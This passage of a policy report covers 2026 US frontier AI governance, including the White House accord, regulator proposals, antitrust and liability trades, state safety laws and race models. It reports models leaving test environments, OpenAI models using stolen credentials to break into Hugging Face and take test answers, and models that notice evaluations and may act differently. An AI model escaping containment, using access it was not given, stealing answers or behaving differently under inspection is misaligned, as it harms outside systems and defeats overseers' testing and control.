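The government acted with few published rules. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, officials who publicly opposed regulation admitted in private that they could not leave the industry entirely alone, and fears about cyberattacks pushed them into "improvised regulation". Improvising let them act within weeks, whereas the FCC took seven years to rule on a plastic cup. But the FCC had to give reasons, so an appeals court could review them and overturn the decision. A restriction is much harder to challenge when the standard behind it is unpublished, and developers can't design models to meet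 a standard they haven't seen.

### The White House accord

By September, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed incidents in which their models reached computer systems outside their test environments. Nolan describes one case in which two OpenAI models got out of a closed test environment and used stolen credentials to enter the systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a site where developers share AI models. There they took the answers to the cybersecurity test OpenAI was giving them.

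On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of six companies: Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Mark Zuckerberg (Meta), Jensen Huang (Nvidia), Sundar Pichai (Google), Greg Brockman (OpenAI's president) and Elon Musk (SpaceX, which owns xAI). Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *AISN #83* that Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. The accord commits each company to "four layers of controls and audits", according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), which quotes and summarises the text. The table compares the accord's clauses with AT&T's 1913 letter, another voluntary promise to the federal government.

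| Clause in the accord | How an outsider could tell that a company broke it | Closest term in the 1913 letter |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls on a model's capabilities and alignment, in training and in use, covering cyber, biological and chemical risks | With difficulty, because each company designs its own controls | Long-distance connections, on terms that fixed the distance and the charge |
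| An internal team that checks the controls and gets problems fixed | The company has no such team | None |
| An independent auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work | The company has not hired one | An offer to consult officials about unfinished purchases |
| An independent board committee that receives the reports | The company has no such committee | None |
| Regular meetings of the companies to update standards | The meetings stop | None, because AT&T made its promise alone |
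| An acknowledgement that legislation "may make sense" later | Nothing to break | None |

AT&T promised to make specific changes to its business, such as selling its Western Union shares, and anyone could see whether it had, whereas the AI companies mostly promised to set up procedures. A company could have a team, an auditor and a committee and still release a dangerous model, as long as its controls worked as the company intended. The auditor's report goes to the board committee, and the companies did not promise to show it to the government or the public.

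Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, also note that the companies were already doing some of the things they promised or had previously committed to them. In the Biden-Harris Administration's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), seven companies agreed to internal and external security testing before release, some of it by independent experts. The 2026 accord goes further because it calls for outsiders to check a company's controls as well as its models, and it makes part of the board responsible.

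*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the first deadlines, which the companies set at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for those controls. The companies agreed only to "aim" for a meeting of the board committee by the same date, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

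A company could meet all these deadlines before its auditor had tested anything, because nobody has set a date for finishing an audit. The deadline for hiring the auditor also falls a month before the deadline for the standards the auditor will check. Each company writes its own standards, so one might pass its audit with weaker controls than a company that fails. Letting companies write their own standards may be reasonable at the start, when nobody knows which controls work best, but it makes the results hard to compare.

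### Who could enforce the accord?

Trump called the accord "morally binding". It has no stated consequences for a company that ignores it (The News International, *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?*, 2026) and creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026).

The task force gives the government a way to follow what the companies do. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and its members include the vice president and the treasury secretary (Carter 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). One of its vice-chairs, Andrew Ferguson, also heads the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can sue companies that deceive their customers. If a signatory advertised an audit that never happened, the FTC might have a case. Investors might have one too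 if the company used the same claim to sell shares to the public. Both kinds of lawsuit punish false statements about safety, so neither would help much against a company that kept its promises badly and said little.

AT&T wrote its letter while the Justice Department was suing it. The AI companies had less to fear from the president, who promised on the day of the signing never to "stifle the growth" of the technology. The summer's restrictions had shown that his officials could hurt a developer, but no clause of the accord links it to those restrictions. In practice, the companies received a promise of restraint. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the accord as a stopgap in place of federal legislation, which Trump opposed and Congress was deadlocked on.

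People involved disagreed about whether the accord needed to be followed by further steps. Amodei and Zuckerberg both called it "a start", but Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the job as done. Rugaber and colleagues interviewed outside experts, who were also divided. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor, thought the accord balanced regulation with the freedom to innovate, including in safety, while his colleague Robin Jia objected to putting "so much faith in self-policing". The recent incidents support Jia's objection, since the companies were already supposed to be testing their models when the incidents happened. The outside auditors could still help by finding problems that the companies' own staff missed, but the public may never learn whether they did.

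### Three designs for a national regulator

The heads of the leading developers had asked for stronger rules than the accord contains. In June and July 2026 Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind each published a plan for outside testing of frontier models before release. Axios compares the plans by the existing institution that each takes as its model:

- Amodei wants a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. It could block a model's release from its first day.
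- Hassabis prefers something like FINRA, the private body that regulates American stockbrokers under federal supervision. The AI industry would pay for it. Its reviews would begin as voluntary, but passing one could later become a condition of entering the market.
- Altman looks to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. An international forum led by the United States would certify countries and companies, and could keep those that failed away from frontier models and markets.

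The three proposals differ mainly in who makes the final decision. Amodei's proposed agency would have the clearest authority, but Congress would have to create it and officials would have to hire people who understand the models. Hassabis's body could start sooner and pay higher salaries, but until its reviews became mandatory, a developer that expected to fail could stay out. Altman's forum is the only one built mainly around other countries, and it would need the most agreement before it could act.

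All three men want the United States to set the terms, instead of what Axios calls a "fragmented patchwork" of states or rival national systems. In American law, this suggests pre-emption, in which federal law displaces state law on the same subject. Pre-emption would be very valuable to a developer that now has to follow several states' AI laws, and it would be one of the few things on offer that only Congress could give securely. Earlier attempts in Congress to displace state AI rules had failed, and Duball reports that the House Speaker, Mike Johnson, considered the solutions in an earlier House report on AI "rendered obsolete".

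If Congress displaced state laws while federal reviews were still voluntary, developers would get their benefit immediately and might never have to accept mandatory reviews in return. AT&T never got full pre-emption of state regulation, since the Communications Act of 1934 let state commissions keep control of charges for calls within their states.

A testing system could also unintentionally protect the leading developers from competition. If certification cost $50 million a year, a developer with revenue of $28 billion would spend less than 0.2 percent of it on certification, while a start-up with revenue of $100 million would spend half. Critics therefore worry about regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation to suit itself. Chen (2026), in *White House AI Accord Raises Monopoly Fears*, reports that 26 state attorneys general asked Congress for AI safety legislation that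 would not shield the leading companies from competition. The three plans partly address this worry by covering only the most powerful models, which would exempt most start-ups but not a small company that released a powerful open-weight model.

### Permission to slow down together

AI companies have also asked the US government for an antitrust exemption so that they can agree on limits to AI development. The case for an exemption rests on a problem that no company can solve alone. Suppose two developers are each deciding whether to delay a new model for three months of extra tests. If both delay, each loses $1 billion in sales. If only one delays, it loses $4 billion as customers move to its competitor, which gains $3 billion. Each release without the extra tests also adds $1 billion to both companies' expected accident losses, because an accident at either would damage the whole industry.

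If its competitor delays, a developer gains $2 billion by releasing early and loses $1 billion by also delaying. If its competitor releases early, the developer loses $2 billion by doing the same and $5 billion by delaying. Releasing early is better in both cases, so both companies do it and lose $2 billion each. If they could agree to delay, they would lose only $1 billion each.

Many people inside the companies seem to believe they are in this position. Nolan reports that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, signed a July statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, but did not request an immediate slowdown. They were particularly concerned about AI systems that design their own successors.

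Antitrust law is an obstacle to a private agreement of this kind. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe structures, and the Court held that competitors could not defend an agreement by claiming that competition itself was dangerous. The Justice Department could promise AI developers not to sue, but state attorneys general and private companies can also bring antitrust cases, and a private company that wins collects three times its losses. A dependable waiver would therefore need an act of Congress, like the one that freed AT&T to merge in 1921.

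*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse" and proposes a way to structure safety talks until better leadership arrives in Washington. FTC Chair Ferguson also doubts the sincerity of companies that ask for more regulation and an exemption at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

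An exemption could increase the companies' profits. If four developers agreed to skip a training run that would have cost each of them $10 billion, they would save $40 billion in total and could keep selling their existing models with less pressure to cut prices. The same agreement might also prevent a catastrophe. Outsiders, and perhaps the companies themselves, would have trouble telling which purpose it served.

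The request may still be sincere. Safety researchers as well as executives signed the July statement, and it asks for government involvement, which a cartel would normally want to avoid. But the companies may not need a broad exemption. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* argues that existing law already leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Companies can, for example, describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would sue. A 1984 law also lets companies that register a joint research project limit their liability to actual rather than triple damages. These routes suit shared tests and warnings about newly found dangers much better than an agreement to stop training.

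The other reason is that the government could impose a limit itself. If a federal law barred every developer from training a certain kind of model, the companies would not need to agree on anything. According to Nolan, experts say the developers want neutral rules that apply to all of them, and someone to verify that a slowdown is happening. A law could provide that, but a waiver would only let the companies promise it to one another. The argument for a waiver is therefore strongest while the government refuses to set limits, which is also when it is least likely to monitor the companies' agreements closely.

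### Protection from lawsuits

Dean Ball, a policy writer who later worked on AI in the Trump White House, suggested a different trade in 2025. Under his proposal, the government would license private organisations to write safety standards and audit AI developers against them. A developer could choose whether to apply for certification. If it passed, people harmed by someone else's misuse of its models could not sue it for damages. It would lose this protection if it stopped meeting the standards, behaved recklessly or deceived its certifier.

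Suppose a criminal uses a certified model to break into a hospital's computers. The hospital could still sue the criminal, but usually not the developer. Without certification, the developer would have to defend itself in court and might have to pay.

As in the AT&T bargain, a company accepts supervision in return for a legal privilege, but this arrangement does not need a monopoly. Any number of developers can hold a certificate, and protecting one takes nothing away from its competitors. Enforcement is also fairly simple, because the certifier can withdraw the certificate and leave the developer open to the same lawsuits as everyone else. The government doesn't have to break up a company or prove a conspiracy.

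How much the trade is worth to AI developers depends on how courts would otherwise treat them, which is still unsettled. Anthropic warned of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" in its share prospectus, according to Duball. If a developer expected lawsuits over misuse to cost it $300 million a year and certification cost $50 million, it would have good reason to apply. If courts rarely held developers responsible for what users did, it would not apply. The protection is therefore most attractive to developers when it would deprive victims of the most compensation.

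Private certifiers might also compete for customers by being lenient. Ball responds that the government could revoke the licence of a certifier that ignored violations. That would work only if officials could recognise a lenient audit, and they might not recognise one until after an accident.

His proposal would also not cover some of the cases that caused the most alarm in 2026. No user told OpenAI's models to break into Hugging Face, so protection against lawsuits over misuse would not apply. OpenAI already faces a class action over that incident. Even a certified developer could still be sued if its AI agents caused harm without a malicious user, so it would still have a reason to be careful.

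### No protected market and no price controls

The US government has not given any AI developer a protected market. No exchange in effect in 2026 offers anything like the freedom to merge that AT&T had under the Willis-Graham Act. The summer's restrictions applied to two of the leading companies and, if anything, gave their competitors a few weeks to catch up.

No regulator sets AI developers' prices either, and they have no general duty to serve everyone. Fortune reports that Anthropic limited Mythos to selected partners and then added another 150 organisations. A telephone company could not have chosen its customers this way. Officials made OpenAI restrict access to GPT-5.6, which is close to the opposite of the common carrier duty. They had a good reason, because a model that can find software flaws is more dangerous in some hands than in others, while a telephone line is fairly safe in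 almost anyone's.

The government therefore has little to take away from a developer that breaks its promises. Regulators could refuse AT&T a rate increase, and from 1921 a federal commission could refuse to exempt its mergers from the antitrust laws. A developer that ignores the accord keeps its customers, its prices and its freedom to release models, unless officials use export controls against it. Another president could also drop the accord as easily as Trump revoked Biden's order.

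## What safety and access duties could be attached, and how would they be enforced?

A government that gave an AI developer something valuable could ask for duties in return, and public utility law provides many such duties. According to Sitaraman, its goals have included building reliable service across whole countries, stopping utilities from favouring some customers over similar ones, and serving social aims such as universal access. A government applying it to AI would have to decide which layers of the industry to regulate and which legal tools suit each one.

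*AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) describes four layers: chips, cloud computing, foundation models and applications. Narechania and Sitaraman (2023) took tools from utility law, including separation of businesses, equal treatment of customers, price regulation, rules that make competing systems work together, and licences to enter the market.

Chips fit utility law least well. Sitaraman notes that utilities usually sell services, which customers can't trade, and that this gives the seller power over its customers. A company that buys a chip can keep it or resell it, but one that rents cloud computing depends on its supplier every day. A guest on PBS's *Amanpour and Company* therefore proposed that cloud companies offer computing power to everyone on the same terms, without favoring firms they have invested in. Foundation models are also a service when a developer keeps them on its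 own computers and sells access. Application makers are mostly customers, whom such rules would protect.

The left's case for regulating AI as a utility is based more on danger and jobs than on competition. In Jacobin, Matt Huber and Holly Buck cite OpenAI's 2025 warning that its models were close to helping novices create known biological threats. They want regulation and a public jobs programme for displaced workers. Altman's prediction that intelligence will be a utility is consistent with this, but it describes how common AI will become, not the duties its sellers would have. Utility law was not designed for the danger that Huber and Buck describe. Equal access to a model that can help make a weapon would increase that danger, so access duties have to be compatible with safety duties.

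### Equal access for business customers

For AI developers, AT&T's duty to connect other telephone companies would become a duty to serve business customers on equal terms. Ramzanali and Rajan's main example is Windsurf, a start-up whose software wrote code using Anthropic's Claude and other models. By April 2025 its annualised revenue was $100 million, and OpenAI was in talks to buy it for $3 billion. Less than a month after reports of a deal, Anthropic gave Windsurf five days' notice that it would cut off the start-up's direct access to some Claude models. Anthropic cited limited capacity, but one of its founders also said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Anthropic also had a competing product, Claude Code. OpenAI never completed the purchase.

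Ramzanali and Rajan propose a law against "unjust or unreasonable discrimination" between similarly situated customers, modelled on the Communications Act of 1934. It would cover prices, speed, reliability and the versions of a model that each customer can use. A developer would have to treat its own applications like any other customer, and could not give them priority access to scarce computing power. It could not charge customers for switching to another model, and it would have to publish its prices and its policies on refusing service. It could still charge more for faster service if similar customers could also buy it.

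Ramzanali and Wheeler apply the same principle to everyday competition. They accept that model developers will build applications, but would stop them from slowing down competitors or cutting off a customer because it competes elsewhere. According to Ramzanali and Rajan, the Federal Trade Commission has already found that a large cloud company gave a start-up lower priority for scarce chips so that it could serve a model developer it had partnered with.

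Much would depend on how "similarly situated" is defined. Ramzanali and Rajan think their rule would have protected Windsurf, but Anthropic could have replied that a customer about to join its main competitor was not in the same situation as the others. A regulator would need to decide in advance whether the rule covers such a customer. Telephone history suggests that it should, since AT&T had to connect MCI even though the two competed.

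The security exception also needs careful drafting. Ramzanali and Rajan want developers to be able to refuse criminals and companies on government sanctions lists. But read literally, their sample clause on malicious activity would free developers from having to protect against it, when the aim is presumably to let them refuse service to prevent it. A broad exception would also let a developer label a competitor a security risk, much as AT&T required protective boxes only for other companies' equipment. For a model with dangerous abilities, the developer could publish the security conditions that customers must meet and serve everyone who meets them.

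### Safety methods and model weights instead of patents

The closest counterpart to AT&T's patent licences would be a duty to share safety methods, such as a test that detects whether a model is deceiving its users. A developer loses little by sharing such a test, and it could help every other company. The 1956 decree required AT&T to supply technical drawings as well as patents, and a developer would similarly have to share the code and data that other laboratories need to repeat its results. Some methods should stay confidential. A published list of test questions soon becomes useless because developers can train their models on it, and a detailed account of how to defeat a safeguard helps attackers.

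Outside researchers could also get access to the model itself while it stays on the developer's computers. They could study it before release, or without the safeguards that apply to ordinary users. The developer could record what they did and end their access if they misused it.

Handing over a model's weights would be a much bigger step than licensing a patent. A patent only describes an invention, so a company with a transistor licence still needed a factory, skilled staff and months of work. AT&T also knew who its licensees were. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. They can be copied in hours, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model.

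A company with the weights can also retrain the model. This is useful for adapting it to a hospital, but it can also remove the model's refusal to help with a cyberattack. The original developer can't see what the company does with its copy or correct a fault discovered later. A court could order a licensee to stop using a patent, but nobody can recall weights from thousands of computers in many countries.

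Some weights could still be released despite these risks. The weights of a weaker model may add little to what people can already download, and open weights give customers an alternative supplier. A sensible agreement would therefore make the release of each model's weights depend on tests of that model, unlike the 1956 rule, which covered nearly every existing patent at once.

### Keeping developers out of their customers' businesses

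The AI counterpart of AT&T's line-of-business limit would stop a developer from competing with the companies that buy its models. Representative Pramila Jayapal proposed a broad version in October 2026. Her framework for a National AI Charter Act is not yet a bill. It would require AI companies to hold a federal charter and renew it every ten years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). A chartered company could own AI infrastructure or AI systems, but not both. It could not run a search engine or a social network, or own a bank, a retailer or a drug company.

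Saxena (2026), in *Rep. Jayapal Proposes Glass Steagall-Style Split Between AI Infrastructure and Systems*, reports that Jayapal, when asked, said Amazon Web Services would have to give up either its cloud or its AI systems. Google, which has chips, a cloud business, models and a search engine, would presumably face an even larger break-up. But the framework doesn't define an "AI company", so it is unclear which businesses would have to separate.

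A narrower rule would let developers build applications but forbid them from using customers' confidential information to do so. Suppose a start-up sells a tool for lawyers and sends a million requests a month to a developer's model. The requests show which features lawyers use most and where the tool fails. Under Ramzanali and Rajan's proposal, the developer could not use that information to design its own legal product.

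The narrow rule avoids the FCC's difficulty in deciding where telephone service ended and computing began. It also lets customers benefit if a developer's own product is better. However, the developer's engineers could have got the same idea from talking to lawyers, and a regulator would struggle to prove that they hadn't. Full separation is easier to check but gives up more benefits. A developer barred from owning a drug company could sell models to drug researchers but not act on its own discoveries.

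### What three states already require

Telephone regulation had no real counterpart to testing a model for dangerous abilities before release or protecting its weights from theft. California, New York and Illinois have already passed laws on these subjects, so an agreement would have to add to them. The table compares the rules for large developers, meaning those with annual revenue of more than about $500 million that have trained a model with over 10²⁶ computing operations.

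| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | Already in force | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but 2028 for frameworks and audits |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Government approval of each model | No | No | No |
| Largest fine for a safety violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

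The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) set the pattern by requiring large developers to publish a framework that explains how they test for catastrophic risks, decide whether a model is safe enough to release, and protect unreleased weights. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Developers must follow their frameworks and publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new model. They must also send the state a summary of any risks from models they use internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. According to ZwillGen, the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

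New York has stronger supervision. A new office in the state's financial regulator can write detailed rules, and large developers must register with it and share its running costs, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* reports that the attorney general announced a separate enforcement team in November 2026.

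The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adds a yearly audit. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The developer must publish the report but can remove trade secrets and security details. But, as under the White House accord, the auditor mainly checks whether the developer meets standards the developer wrote.

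None of the three laws sets a minimum level of safety, lets an official stop a release, or gives business customers a right to equal access. An agreement could add all of these. It could also set larger fines, since the hypothetical developer with revenue of $28 billion a year takes in $1 million every 19 minutes.

An agreement could also weaken existing safeguards. In June 2026, Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte released a draft law that would stop states from requiring tests before release (Insurance Journal, 2026). According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the law would displace state rules on model development for three years, or longer if Congress renewed it. If an agreement rewarded a developer with this relief from state rules, it would first have to replace whatever safeguards the states had lost.

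Developers may be able to avoid duplicate reports without pre-emption. New York can accept an equivalent federal reporting system in place of its own, and Illinois can do so if the federal system also requires independent audits.

### A hypothetical agreement

Suppose Congress lets the imaginary developer merge with a competitor and exempts it for five years from state laws on model development. In return, the developer accepts the duties in this table.

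| Duty | Measure | Inspector | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal access for business customers | Price, speed and quality for similar customers | Competition regulator | Refunds and a fine of up to 5% of revenue |
| No use of customers' confidential data to compete with them | Records of who used the data and why | Competition regulator | Sale of the competing product |
| Sharing of safety methods | Whether another laboratory can repeat the results | Government testing centre | Daily fine until it shares them |
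| Access for outside researchers | Days from approval of a project to access | Science agency | Daily fine |
| Testing before release | Results on confidential tests, against limits set in advance | Government testing centre | No release |
| Security of weights | Whether a hired team of attackers can copy them | Security agency | No new training runs until the developer fixes the fault |
| Incident reports | Hours from discovery to report | Safety office | Fine of up to 5% of revenue for concealment |
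| Yearly audit | Whether the safety controls work | Auditor chosen by the government and paid by the developer | Loss of the state-law exemption for serious, uncorrected failures |

Equal access is among the easier duties to enforce, because the customer harmed by a violation usually notices. Windsurf knew at once that it had lost access to Claude, but a small drop in quality is harder to detect. Suppose the developer's own application gets correct answers 80 percent of the time and a competitor gets 78 percent from what should be the same model. With 100 test questions for each, chance alone would often produce a larger gap. With 10,000 each, a two-point gap would be strong evidence of unequal treatment. The inspector would also need the developer's internal records, because the developer might recognise the test accounts and serve them better than real customers.

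The confidential-data duty would be easier to break unnoticed because it depends on records the developer keeps about itself. Employees who report violations would probably matter more here than routine inspections. An inspector can easily time how long researchers wait for access, but should also check that they get the newest model. A duty to share safety methods would be harder to enforce, because a regulator can't easily tell when a developer has withheld a discovery nobody else knows about.

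Theft of model weights can go unnoticed because a thief can copy them and leave the originals in place. A year without a reported theft could therefore mean that security was good or that nobody noticed a theft. Hiring a team to try to steal the weights gives better evidence, although a failed attempt shows only that this team could not get in with the time and money it had.

Incident reports are equally ambiguous. Fining developers for each incident would discourage them from looking for incidents, so the penalties in the table are for concealment instead. What developers must report also depends on how an incident is defined. Under all three state laws, a model that escapes control counts as a critical incident if it causes death or injury. Otherwise, the main way it can qualify is by deceiving its developer to defeat its controls, in a way that clearly raises the risk of catastrophe. It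 is unclear whether OpenAI's models met that definition when they broke into Hugging Face during a test. An agreement could instead require a report whenever a model enters an outside system without permission.

### Why an unsafe model is hard to recognise

Testing before release is the most important row in the table and the hardest to measure. A model can answer millions of questions well and still fail dangerously on a rare one. Let *p* be the chance of a dangerous failure on each request. If an inspector makes *N* independent requests and sees no failure, the highest value of *p* that remains plausible at the usual 95 percent confidence level comes from

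(1 − *p*)^*N* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*N*

After 100,000 clean tests, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 100,000. At that rate, a model that handles a billion requests a day would fail 30,000 times a day. To be confident that the model fails no more than once a day on average, the inspector would need about three billion clean tests.

Even this calculation is too optimistic, because it assumes that test requests resemble real ones and that the model behaves the same way in both cases. Criminals will look for requests that the inspector did not think of. Jacobin cites a 2025 report commissioned by the state of California, which found that new models can often detect when someone is evaluating them. A model could therefore behave differently during an inspection, whereas a telephone line works the same way when an engineer is testing it.

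Inspectors can learn more from testing what a model can do. If it breaks into a well-defended computer during a test, they know it can do this and can require stronger safeguards. They learn less from a failed attempt. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that newer models perform better when given more computing time on a question. A model that fails a test with an hour of computing might pass with a week's worth, and a determined attacker might pay for the week.

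Ball and Ramakrishnan also criticise laws that use training computation to decide which models to cover. OpenAI's o1-mini was almost certainly below the usual threshold of 10²⁶ operations, yet it beat many larger models at coding and mathematics. They would instead regulate developers based on criteria such as spending on AI research. An agreement with a named developer doesn't need a computation threshold, because it can cover every model the developer trains.

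Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that the main purpose of regulation at this stage may be to help the public and officials understand the risks. On that view, a testing duty is worth having even if no test can certify a model as safe. But the law should describe a successful result as "passed the required tests" rather than "safe", because an inspector can support only the first claim. A developer would have every reason to advertise an official certificate as proof of safety.

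Because slow service is easier to measure than poor safety work, the agreement could also skew a developer's priorities. If fines were certain for slow service but unlikely for poor safety work, the developer would put its best engineers on speed. The government could reduce this problem by letting inspectors delay a release until the developer produces evidence of safety. This would cause some needless delays, and the regulator would need to give reasons that a court could review.

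### Would the government carry out its threat?

Losing its legal privileges would hurt the developer most, but the government might hesitate to revoke them. After several years, hospitals, banks and the armed forces might depend on the developer's models. Ending the exemption from state law would be fairly simple, but undoing the merger would mean breaking up a company that the government relied on. The government's reliance on AT&T helped to defeat one attempt to break it up, and the next took more than seven years to settle.

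A penalty deters a developer that cares only about money if

*d* × *w* × *L* > *G*

Here *d* is the chance that the government detects a violation, *w* is the chance that it then imposes the penalty, *L* is the developer's loss and *G* is what it gains from the violation. Suppose the developer would save $500 million by skipping safety work, and inspectors would detect this half the time. Losing its privileges would cost it $10 billion, but it believes there is only a 5 percent chance that the government would revoke them. The expected penalty is $250 million, which is less than the developer would save, so the threat doesn't deter it. A fine of 5 percent of revenue would be $1.4 billion. If the government would impose it nine times out of ten, the expected penalty is $630 million, which is more than the developer would save, so the fine is a better deterrent even though it is smaller.

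A threat to block a new model is also more credible than a threat to withdraw an old one, because hospitals could keep using the existing model while the developer lost sales from its replacement. Regulators had similar leverage over AT&T because they could refuse it a rate increase without interrupting anyone's telephone service. Jayapal's framework would let federal inspectors order emergency shutdowns, and Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* describes a bipartisan bill that would give the Department of Homeland Security a similar power. Such a power could be vital if a model were out of control, but officials would be reluctant to use it to punish late paperwork.

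An expiry date would make the loss of privileges more likely, because the government would not have to act to end them. The House draft's three-year limit on pre-emption and Jayapal's ten-year charter both work this way. The developer would have to persuade Congress or a regulator to renew its privileges, although either would probably be sympathetic to a company the state depended on. The government would be in a stronger position if it kept contracts with at least one other developer and regularly tested whether its agencies could switch. That would be difficult if the agreement had allowed the only good alternative to merge with the protected company.

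Penalizing individuals would avoid some of this dependence. Jayapal wants executives to certify compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury. Prosecuting an executive who lied would not interrupt anyone's service, but the penalty would not apply to an executive who honestly believed the results of a weak test.

The agreement could also let people outside the federal government enforce it. Illinois allows only its attorney general to sue for the fines in its safety law, while Ramzanali and Rajan suggest that state attorneys general and private companies might enforce equal access. A start-up that lost access would have a strong reason to sue, even if the federal government chose not to act. Safety duties have no such obvious plaintiff, because the people an unsafe model might harm usually won't know it until the harm has happened.

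## Would protecting one developer make AI safer?

A developer that skips safety tests gains mainly by reaching customers before its competitors do. With no domestic competitors, it would gain less by skipping tests, and the government might not need to watch it so closely. This is the main safety argument for protecting one developer, and it applies whether or not the market would produce a monopoly on its own.

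### Bostrom's single company

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) describes one form a protected developer could take. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do most mental work as well as people can. In the single-company version of the model, a publicly traded American firm called AGI Corp gets subsidies, tax breaks and rules that hinder its competitors, for example by restricting their access to advanced chips. It can also buy competitors, because the government agrees not to enforce antitrust law against it. An appendix adds the option of requiring a licence for AGI projects and giving one only to AGI Corp. The Willis-Graham Act of 1921 let AT&T buy its competitors but did not make competing with it illegal.

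In return, AGI Corp would have to obey American safety law. The government could block products it considered unsafe, or halt work on more advanced models until the company met certain standards.

The paper "remains agnostic" about whether one company would be better than several, and Bostrom says in a preamble that he does not have a high level of conviction in the model as a whole. The choice depends on what kind of technology AGI is. If it resembles earlier technologies, competition should bring faster progress and better value for customers. But if an AI might escape its developers' control, the leading developer may need to stop at a critical point and test more safeguards, which is easier if nobody is close behind. A single company could also refuse to build a harmful product without a competitor building it instead.

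Protection might also let a developer charge its customers for safety work, although AT&T's research spending shows that a secure income doesn't guarantee the right research. A regulator with 200 inspectors could send all of them to one company instead of 50 to each of four. There would also be fewer sets of model weights to guard. If each of four developers has an independent 5 percent chance of having its weights stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 18.5 percent. Having only one developer would lower the risk of theft unless that developer's own chance exceeded 18.5 percent.

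### A race between two developers

Suppose two developers compete for a market worth $100 billion, and each must choose between speed and care. If they choose the same way, they split the market equally. If only one chooses speed, it gets $80 billion and the other gets $20 billion. Each developer that chooses speed has a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster that destroys both businesses. Care carries no such risk. The table shows how much each developer can expect to get, in billions of dollars.

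| | B chooses care | B chooses speed |
|---|---|---|
| A chooses care | A: 50, B: 50 | A: 18, B: 72 |
| A chooses speed | A: 72, B: 18 | A: 40.5, B: 40.5 |

The faster developer expects $72 billion, which is 90 percent of $80 billion, because it earns nothing if there is a disaster. When both choose speed, each earns $50 billion only if both avoid a disaster, so each expects 0.9 × 0.9 × $50 billion, or $40.5 billion.

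Each developer does better by choosing speed, whatever the other does. Both therefore choose speed, although both would be better off if both chose care, and the chance of a disaster is 19 percent. If the government protects A and closes B, A gets the whole market either way, so care is worth $100 billion to it and speed $90 billion. A then chooses care, which eliminates the risk of a disaster.

However, a protected developer still weighs only its own losses. Suppose speed has a 3 percent chance of causing a disaster instead of 10, and care costs the developer $5 billion by delaying its income. Speed is then worth $97 billion and care $95 billion, so the developer chooses speed. The public might reasonably prefer care, because it could lose far more than one company's business.

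Two developers may also restrain themselves if the danger is great enough. If speed has a 50 percent chance of causing a disaster, a developer whose competitor is careful can expect $50 billion from care and $40 billion from speed. If the competitor chooses speed, the developer can expect $10 billion from care and $12.5 billion from speed. Each developer therefore wants to be careful only if it trusts the other to be careful too. This holds in the example when the risk is between 37.5 and 60 percent. Both developers choose speed below that range and care above it.

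In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find the same three possibilities in a much richer model, in which two companies can change speed at any time while safety research advances steadily. They also find that restraint is harder to maintain when companies can hide new capabilities for a while, because a cheater can build a larger lead before its competitor responds. Requiring developers to disclose what their unreleased models can do might therefore achieve some of what protection would.

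The 37.5 percent threshold is high because a developer in the example loses only its business in a disaster. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* uses a similar model, in which mutual restraint becomes stable once the risk passes 10 percent if losing control of an AI is nine times as bad as winning the race is good. Executives who fear for their own lives, and not just their companies, might therefore agree to slow down at fairly low levels of risk, provided each could verify that the others had slowed down too.

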